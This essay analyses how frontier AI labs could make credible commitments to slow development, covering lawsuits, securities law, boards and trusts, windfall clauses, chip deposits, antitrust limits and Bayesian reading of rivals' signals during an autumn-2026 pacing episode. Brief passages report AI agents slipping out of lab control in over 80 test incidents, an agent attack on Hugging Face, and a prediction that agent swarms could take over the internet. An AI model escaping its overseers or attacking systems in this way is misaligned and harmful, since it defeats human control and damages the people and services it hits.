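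California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has used an older law against OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the November suit calls the company's safety promises deceptive. According to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major lab has identified.

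The possible penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents against each of the two defendants, the company and its foundation, the total would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted each person deceived as a violation instead, which would bring the total to $5 billion for a million people. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. If the suit succeeds, labs will have a strong reason to make their safety claims accurate, though they could do that by claiming less.

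Securities law has applied more strongly to Anthropic since its share offering in November. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover losses caused by a materially false statement in the offering documents, even if the company made an honest mistake. Investors paid $81 billion for the shares, which is the theoretical limit on what they could recover this way. For statements outside those documents, such as Amodei's essays, investors generally have to prove that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. This second kind of liability also covers private share sales, so it applies to OpenAI too.

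Both rules punish deception rather than a change of plan. If Anthropic says that it has not started a training run when it has, it risks a lawsuit. If it sincerely plans to wait six weeks and later decides to wait three, it has probably deceived nobody. Investors must also show a loss to recover anything. If a lab broke a promise to slow down, its shares might rise, and its shareholders would then have no loss to claim, however badly the breach hurt a rival. Securities law therefore makes a lab's factual reports more believable, but does little to make it keep a promise that goes against its interests.

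### Boards, trusts and limits on profit

A lab could instead give someone inside the company the power to enforce its promises. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The law protects directors who slow down at shareholders' expense, but seldom punishes those who don't. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed Delaware company such as Anthropic, $2 million of stock is enough to qualify. A rival could in principle buy the right to sue, but it would probably lose, because courts defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

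Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic designed the trust so that they would eventually choose a majority of the board. They could replace directors who abandoned a pledge, which would punish the people responsible rather than the company. But the original design lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. And in February 2026, the trust did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

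OpenAI accepted outside conditions in 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to restructure. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions. The most important requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit's board can also halt a model's release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested delays twice and met no resistance.

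This veto could protect a rival better than a fine, because a lab cannot pay to ignore it. Its weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. In September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also serve on the company's. The agreements required a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the October 2025 restructuring, and OpenAI had not yet named one. There was also no public evidence that the committee had its own staff.

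The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, lowers the reward for cheating instead of raising the penalty. A lab that signs one promises to give away a large share of any enormous profits, such as those above 1 percent of the world's economic output. It would owe the money whether or not it had broken a promise. If an opportunist lab in the two-lab game had to give away half of everything above 10, cheating would earn it 13 instead of 16, and the penalty needed to keep it honest in Case 1 would fall from 6 to 3.

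One percent of world output is more than $1 trillion a year, so the clause would not affect a lab with an ordinary commercial lead. It would matter if one lab came close to the overwhelming advantage that Patell and Guest describe, although courts might then struggle to collect the money. No major lab has adopted the clause. OpenAI had a similar cap on investors' profits but removed it when it restructured.

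### Deposits that a lab could lose

The most direct way to make reneging expensive would be a contract between labs. One lab could agree to pay a rival $5 billion if the first lab resumed training before an agreed date. But American courts will not enforce a sum meant to punish. The amount has to be a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss. If a lab would gain 6 by cheating and its rival would lose only 4, a payment that a court would enforce might not deter the cheating. No lab has announced a contract of this kind.

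A deposit with a third party would at least shift the burden of suing to the lab, which would have to go to court to get its money back if it broke its pledge. Patell and Guest consider using such an escrow to back an American promise of restraint and find three difficulties, which look somewhat different for a lab.

The first is when to return the deposit, because a state could wait until it had its assets back and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest keeping AI chips indefinitely in another jurisdiction, where the United States could use them remotely and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. Alternatively, the holder could return the assets a set time after the United States reached some level of AI development, giving other countries a safe period to negotiate or catch up.

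Chips would make good collateral because a lab could keep using them to serve customers. If Anthropic kept a tenth of its computing capacity with a host that could cut off access for a year if the lab broke its pledge, it would risk losing about $4 billion of computing at its current rate of spending, nearly three times the European fine estimated above. Losing the chips would also slow the lab down in the race with its rivals. Losing a cash deposit of the same size would punish the lab without slowing it down, and the deposit would cost even a lab that kept its pledge the return it could have earned on the money.

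The second difficulty is setting the size of the deposit, which must be large enough to deter a breach but small enough to be politically possible. Powerful AI might also make a country so rich that a sum that seems vast today would become trivial, so Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit over time. A lab is usually less tempted to break its pledge than a state is, but the chips it deposits lose value as better ones appear, so it would have to keep replacing them to maintain the same penalty.

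The third is that a state might take its assets back by force. Patell and Guest partly answer this by suggesting that the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack, so an aggressor would have to strike the holder and its victim at the same time. A company has no army, but it could move its most important work off the chips before reneging, or ask its government to put pressure on the host. The company would also have to trust the host not to invent a breach to seize the chips. Embedded evaluators could help by establishing whether a breach had occurred.

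No major lab has announced a deposit of this kind either. Finding a suitable host would take time, and if only one lab pledged its chips, it would bear a risk that its rivals did not.

### When cooperation looks like a cartel

Labs could share that risk by binding themselves together, but American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms.

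An agreement to pause development could look like an agreement to restrict output. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which labs stop work on similar models after one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead examines four versions of it.

| Version | What holds the labs to it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the labs | Considerable |
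| Mutual auditor | Each lab's contract with the same auditor | Uncertain, with some argument for the rule of reason |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None |

Of the three private versions, the one that binds labs least is the safest legally. A lab that pauses on its own has made no agreement, but its rivals can rely only on its word. Rivals could enforce a contract, but a prosecutor might also use it as evidence of a conspiracy. A law avoids this problem, which helps explain why Amodei wants government support for coordination he calls "legally challenging".

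OpenAI's Charter is an example of this conflict. Felstead argues that OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another project might be lawful if OpenAI acted alone, but that the Charter also promises to assist the project, which would presumably require the other lab's consent. The two labs might then have an illegal agreement to restrict output. According to Not For Private Gain, the restructuring agreements require OpenAI to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. OpenAI may therefore have told two attorneys general that it will follow principles that federal law could stop it from following.

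Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, doubts that most safety cooperation is illegal. Joint testing and sharing incident reports would probably be legal under the rule of reason. But a lawsuit is expensive even for the winner, and legal uncertainty may deter labs from trying. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been a reason OpenAI and Anthropic used only public models when they tested each other's models in 2025.

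Felstead proposes several remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees many joint research ventures the rule of reason but excludes restrictions on output. The amendment would allow pauses linked to specific dangers, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.
- Congress could also exempt the exchange of information about AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
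- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add a safe harbor for AI safety research.
- Labs could ask the Justice Department to review a proposed agreement in advance.

Only the first option would directly protect an agreement to pause. The information exemption would help labs detect breaches but would not let them promise restraint. Guidelines and advance reviews are quicker than legislation, but Felstead notes that guidance does not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and a new administration may change its priorities. A lab deciding whether to rely on a rival's pledge for several years would want the statute.

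### How tightly should a lab bind itself?

The penalty for breaking a pledge can also be too high. If a danger threshold turns out to cover harmless models, honest labs face that penalty too.

In Case 2, any penalty above 4 kept the opportunist from promising, and the cooperative lab earned 10 if its rival trusted it and 3 in an open race. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the stopping rule will apply to a harmless model, and that the lab would then lose 20 by stopping. With a penalty of 5, the lab would break the rule and accept the penalty, for an average loss of 1.5, and the promise would still be worth 8.5. With a penalty of 30, the lab would stop needlessly, for an average loss of 6, and the promise would be worth only 4. If the chance of a mistake were 40 percent under that higher penalty, the promise would be worth 2, and the cooperative lab would prefer to race for 3.

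The penalty should not be made as large as possible. The smaller penalty is already enough to deter the opportunist, while the larger one would put off the lab it was meant to help. A rival may still want a wide margin, because it can only guess how much the opportunist stands to gain.

Too much flexibility is just as damaging. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework left the safeguards for models at the critical level to a later update. When Astra came close to that level in August 2026, OpenAI had not written the update, so nobody could accuse it of breaking a standard. Not For Private Gain criticizes the company for having to improvise its safeguards.

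A lab can keep some flexibility by letting someone else decide when an exception applies. Evaluators who already work inside the company could confirm that a threshold was badly drawn, and the lab would owe the penalty only if it resumed work without their agreement. This would work poorly if the lab could dismiss the evaluators at will, so the contract would have to protect their jobs for as long as the pledge lasted.

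Another option is to make the promise strict but short. If the stopping rule expired after a few months unless the labs renewed it, a lab might lose 5 instead of 20 from a needless stop. At a 30 percent chance of a mistake, the average loss would be 1.5, even with a penalty of 30. The time limit in Felstead's proposed amendment would therefore help honest labs as well as satisfy antitrust lawyers. But an opportunist that expected its best chance to come with a later model could keep a short promise until it expired and then decline to renew it.

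## What can a rival conclude about a lab's intentions?

A rival starts with a guess about whether a lab is willing to cooperate on safety, then revises it when the lab gives money, delays a model or signs a pledge. These actions rarely prove anything. How much the rival should revise its guess depends on how differently willing and unwilling labs would have behaved.

### How far a signal should move a guess

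Suppose lab B thinks there is a 40 percent chance that lab A is cooperative. A then sends a signal that 90 percent of cooperative labs and 60 percent of opportunists would send. Of 100 labs like A, 40 would be cooperative, and 36 of those would send the signal. Of the 60 opportunists, 36 would also send it. Half of the senders are cooperative, so B should raise its estimate to 50 percent. If only 10 percent of opportunists sent the signal, 6 of the 42 senders would be opportunists, and B should raise its estimate to about 86 percent.

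This is Bayes' rule, and B can also apply it when A stays silent. In every row of the table, B starts at 40 percent.

| Cooperative labs send it | Opportunists send it | B's estimate after the signal | B's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 90% of the time | 40% | 40% |
| 90% of the time | 60% of the time | 50% | 14% |
| 90% of the time | 10% of the time | 86% | 7% |
| 30% of the time | 3% of the time | 87% | 32% |

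The calculation doesn't include the cost of the signal. A gift of $1 billion that both types would make 90 percent of the time doesn't change B's belief about which type A is. The last row describes an act that even cooperative labs seldom perform. B learns a great deal if A does it and very little if A doesn't.

In the earlier example from Martin's model, B needed an estimate above two-thirds before it could cooperate. To get there from 40 percent, B needs a signal that cooperative labs are more than three times as likely as opportunists to send. Several weaker signals can also be enough. Three acts that each fit the table's second row would raise B's estimate to 69 percent, but only if they are independent. If a single motive, such as fear of regulation, would lead an opportunist to do all three, B learns little from the second and third.

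B also has to guess how often opportunists would send the signal. If it thinks 10 percent and 60 percent equally likely, it should use the average, 35 percent, and its estimate rises only to 63 percent.

When A signs a pledge, B must also estimate how likely A is to keep it, because B's choice depends on that. Suppose every lab would sign, so A's signature leaves B's estimate of the chance that A is cooperative at 40 percent. If cooperative labs always keep the pledge and the penalty makes 45 percent of opportunists keep it too, the chance that A keeps it is 67 percent, which is just enough for B to cooperate.

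### When the lab changes, or the prize does

These estimates describe A at the time of the signal, but B needs to know how A will behave later. Patell and Guest identify two things that can go wrong in between, type shift and power shift.

In a type shift, the sender's preferences change after it has signaled. Patell and Guest have in mind a new administration, or officials whose aims change as dominance gets closer. A company's preferences can also change if its board replaces the chief executive, as OpenAI's briefly did in 2023, or if its owners change. Since November, Anthropic has had public shareholders, who may care less about its mission than its founders do.

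In their model, a restrained state turns aggressive with probability *p* before it gains its decisive advantage. The other state stays at peace only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*_B

where *c* is the cost of a war and *V*_B is what the other state would lose if its rival exploited the advantage. If exploitation is ten times as bad as war, a chance of just over 10 percent is enough to bring on a war. The same problem weakens trust between labs. Suppose a strong signal has brought B to 86 percent. If there is a 25 percent chance that a cooperative A will turn opportunist before the pledge matters, B should put the chance of facing a cooperative lab at only 64 percent, which is below two-thirds.

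The formula overstates the danger that a type shift poses to a pledge with a large enough penalty. Patell and Guest apply it to a pledge whose penalty is at least as large as an aggressive state's prize. A state that turned aggressive would still face that penalty, so it would still hold back. The shift would undo the pledge only if the new leaders valued the prize at more than the penalty.

A lab can allow for a later change in its intentions by setting a higher penalty. In Case 2 of the two-lab game, a penalty of 5 kept the opportunist from promising. But a cooperative lab that promised and then turned opportunist would earn 11 by reneging and 10 by keeping its word, so it would renege. With a penalty above 6, it would keep its word.

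Money already spent offers no such protection. B can learn something from a donation about the people who approved it, but their successors can race without losing anything more. Type shifts therefore weaken sunk cost signals more than tied-hands signals. A rival should want a new signal whenever a lab changes its leaders or owners, much as Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy can refresh old assurances.

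In a power shift, the sender's opportunities grow until a penalty that deters it today is small by comparison. The European fine, for example, is at most 3 percent of annual revenue. If breaking a pledge gave Anthropic a lead that multiplied its $46 billion annual revenue by ten, the maximum fine would rise to about $14 billion, while revenue would rise by $414 billion. Even if only a tenth of that increase were profit, the gain would be three times the fine.

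A power shift weakens tied-hands signals more than sunk-cost signals, because only the penalty keeps an opportunist to its word. It weakens sunk-cost signals too, since an opportunist that expects a larger prize will give up more to be trusted. But a gift made before anyone foresaw the prize keeps some of its value as evidence, because the lab had less reason to pretend at the time.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the other side is unsure that its rival will gain a decisive advantage, or expects to catch up. If it expects to catch up, the rival's promise needs to hold only until it does. That could be a short time among labs a few months apart, unless the leader's AI begins to widen the gap by itself.

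### Warnings that look like tactics

A lab may also try to slow its rivals by telling them about a danger it has found. The rivals then have to judge both the evidence and the lab's reasons for sharing it, because a false alarm that slows them down gives the lab an advantage.

Suppose B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the next generation of models will be dangerous. An honest lab would warn of the danger 90 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not. After a warning from such a lab, B should raise its estimate to 69 percent. If B suspects that A would warn half the time even when there was no danger, the same warning should raise the estimate to only 31 percent.

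*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, examines this problem with two competing labs. Each lab has a private early warning system and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

One result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system stays in its old state after the conditions that produced it have changed. Because the labs fear losing their positions, they set too high a threshold of risk for taking action, and even compelling evidence then fails to bring about joint action.

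The other result is that sharing only the most alarming findings makes a lab's warning sound more severe but can also undermine trust in all the evidence the lab shares. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it independently. A lab that wants to be believed therefore has reason to share the test as well as the result, so that the rival can run the test on its own models.

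Amodei's September essay contains both kinds of warning. One of his two reasons for slowing down was the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed even though doing so hurt the company, and which METR had investigated. The essay also predicts that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Rivals can read METR's findings, but they can't check the prediction until it is too late to act on it.

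Belief in the danger may not be enough either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the loser gets almost nothing. A limited disaster may convince every player that the danger is greater than they thought, yet the pressure to deploy first hardly changes. If a player rates its own chances above its rival's, the disaster even speeds up the race. According to the paper, a disaster would help only if it led to new rules on liability or on sharing windfall profits. This conclusion is much gloomier than Fudenberg and Koh's, because in their model both firms can keep earning profits as long as no disaster occurs.

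The summer of 2026 fits neither extreme, because the labs' incentives changed along with their beliefs. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to pause some training, but it also brought lawsuits and the prospect of new laws.

### Nine hours in September

The calls for pacing in autumn 2026 gave the labs a chance to see how their rivals would respond. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports how they responded on Saturday, September 12. Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m., Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

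Musk's support was the most surprising, because he had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. But endorsing an essay is cheap talk, and none of the three named a training run they would delay in return. If 90 percent of cooperative labs and 85 percent of opportunists would have endorsed the essay, a rival that saw a 40 percent chance that a lab was cooperative should raise its estimate to only 41 percent.

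An opportunist had good reason to endorse the essay. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and Berkowitz reports that legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to stay in session and act. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

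Late that night David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture means an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Sacks had spent the day promoting the argument that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, so he was probably more interested in showing that the labs were bluffing than in slowing anyone down.

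Sacks was right that a lab's actions would be better evidence of its intentions than its words, but he inferred too much from inaction. A cooperative lab may still refuse to slow down alone. The July employee statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country against slowing down alone. Suppose cooperative labs would accept the dare 30 percent of the time and opportunists 3 percent, as in the last row of the table. Accepting would raise a rival's estimate of the probability that a lab is cooperative to 87 percent. Refusing would lower it only to 32 percent, so a refusal would be weak evidence of bad faith.

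*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a cooperative lab another reason to refuse to slow down alone. In an illustrative simulation, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months. A common rule on research would stretch that to 69 months. One lab's restraint does not slow the race in this model, because the others still gain as much as before from speeding up. A lab that slows down alone may therefore give up a great deal and gain the world little time. The lab can still learn whether its rivals will follow, and they can learn something about it.

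The labs gave Sacks different answers. Amodei had already committed Anthropic to outside evaluators, but wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support. ABC News reported that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. OpenAI gave up nothing at the time by saying this, but the statement makes it harder for the company to blame Congress if OpenAI fails to act.

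### What the labs did next

Problems with its own models prompted OpenAI to pause training in September and to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In November it admitted outside assessors, which partly matched a rival's step.

Anthropic let METR's team in and, on November 30, announced that it would delay its next pretraining run. In between, on November 5, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that, according to an outside group, the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. This is less damning than it sounds, because much of the acceleration could have come before the call to slow down. Amodei had complained in his essay that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. Still, the report shows how far Anthropic would have to slow down just to return to its 2025 pace.

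Four days later Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. These launches give a rival poor evidence of bad faith. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting technical progress, which would "still seem fast". The labs may also have done much of the training before September, and both types of lab like to sell a finished model. The launches do show that the endorsements did not keep either company from competing.

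Neither Hassabis nor Musk had promised anything specific, and the White House Accord, which their companies signed, does not require a slowdown. Rivals therefore have much less evidence about these companies' intentions than about Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

By early December, no lab had publicly responded to another's delay with a matching one. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, Anthropic still released its own flagship six weeks later. OpenAI had not asked Anthropic to hold it back, so the release is weak evidence that Anthropic was unwilling to cooperate. When Anthropic later delayed its own training run, Amodei described the decision as proactive rather than as a response to OpenAI.

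Anthropic's delay gives its rivals a clearer chance to reciprocate. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay later the same day, proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. Publishing an essay is a weaker response than delaying training, but OpenAI had had only a few hours to respond. A rival that wanted to match the six-week delay might reasonably take more than a few days to decide.

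### Reassurance or positioning?

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's concern, though genuine, "takes a back seat" to commercial ambition, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. Karpf also objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would require its competitors to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and Anthropic could revise the proposals whenever they got in its way.

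This is a serious objection, because an opportunist would support a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself. But the rule would also appeal to a cooperative lab, which would itself adopt the practices it wanted others to follow. The share offering is ambiguous for a similar reason. It gave Anthropic money to race with, but a lab that expected its rivals to race might want the money even if it preferred that everyone slow down.

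Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doesn't give Anthropic full credit for its record. Amodei claims that the company has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite short-term losses and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that are hard to see.

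The dispute is partly about who the audience was. Rosenstock points out that one public signal can mean different things to competitors, customers and regulators. Amodei may have wanted to reassure OpenAI, impress investors and influence Congress with the same essay. A rival needs to estimate what Anthropic would do if the other labs slowed down, not which motive was the real one, since a lab with mixed motives might still keep its side of the bargain.

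The timing helps rule out the simplest cynical explanations. Anthropic announced its delay after both the November 3 election and its share offering. If its call for pacing had been only an election-season trick or a way to sell shares, Anthropic could have dropped it by then. Anthropic had less to lose by waiting at that point, with a new flagship on sale and $81 billion raised, but a company with only those two aims would have had no reason to wait at all.

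The timing is also consistent with a lab positioning itself before regulation. The Democrats' gains in the midterms made new rules more likely, and Lotz reports that calls for restrictions on AI development were growing. A lab that wanted to shape those rules had more reason to look responsible in late November than in September.

The details of Amodei's proposals are better evidence on that point. A company bent on regulatory capture would probably want a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and protected companies that complied from lawsuits. In his November essay, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Amodei asks for nearly the opposite. He wants federal law to be mostly a floor that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to shield a company from liability. He also rejects the idea that liability is enough by itself. Sacks, by contrast, would rather discipline AI companies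 through product liability than through a system of government approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Amodei's position could expose Anthropic to real costs, but so far it is only a position. Anthropic's lobbying on an actual bill would reveal more, especially if a clause threatened its lead.

If a rival judged that a cooperative lab was twice as likely as an opportunist to have done what Anthropic did that autumn, it should raise its estimate that Anthropic is cooperative from 40 percent to 57 percent. That is a real change but still short of two-thirds. Someone who agreed with Karpf might put the ratio close to one and barely change their estimate. The disagreement is about what an opportunist would have done in Anthropic's place, so the most useful evidence is of conduct that an opportunist would find hard to copy.

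One such test will come in January, when the six weeks are up. If another lab has delayed a training run by then, a cooperative Anthropic should be willing to wait longer, while an opportunist would start at once and take the lead. If nobody has followed, rivals will learn little about Anthropic's type if it resumes, because both types would probably do so. Its evaluators could also report whether it spent the time on security and alignment, as promised, or on preparing a larger run.

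A lab could learn more about its rivals' intentions, and reveal more about its own, by making them a precise offer. It could say which training run it would postpone, for how long, what the others would have to do in return, and how outsiders would check. An opportunist that prefers racing to honest restraint can keep praising pacing in general, but it would hesitate to propose specific terms that a rival might accept. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*, wanted labs to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. Antitrust law limits what labs can agree to, so they would need legal advice first.
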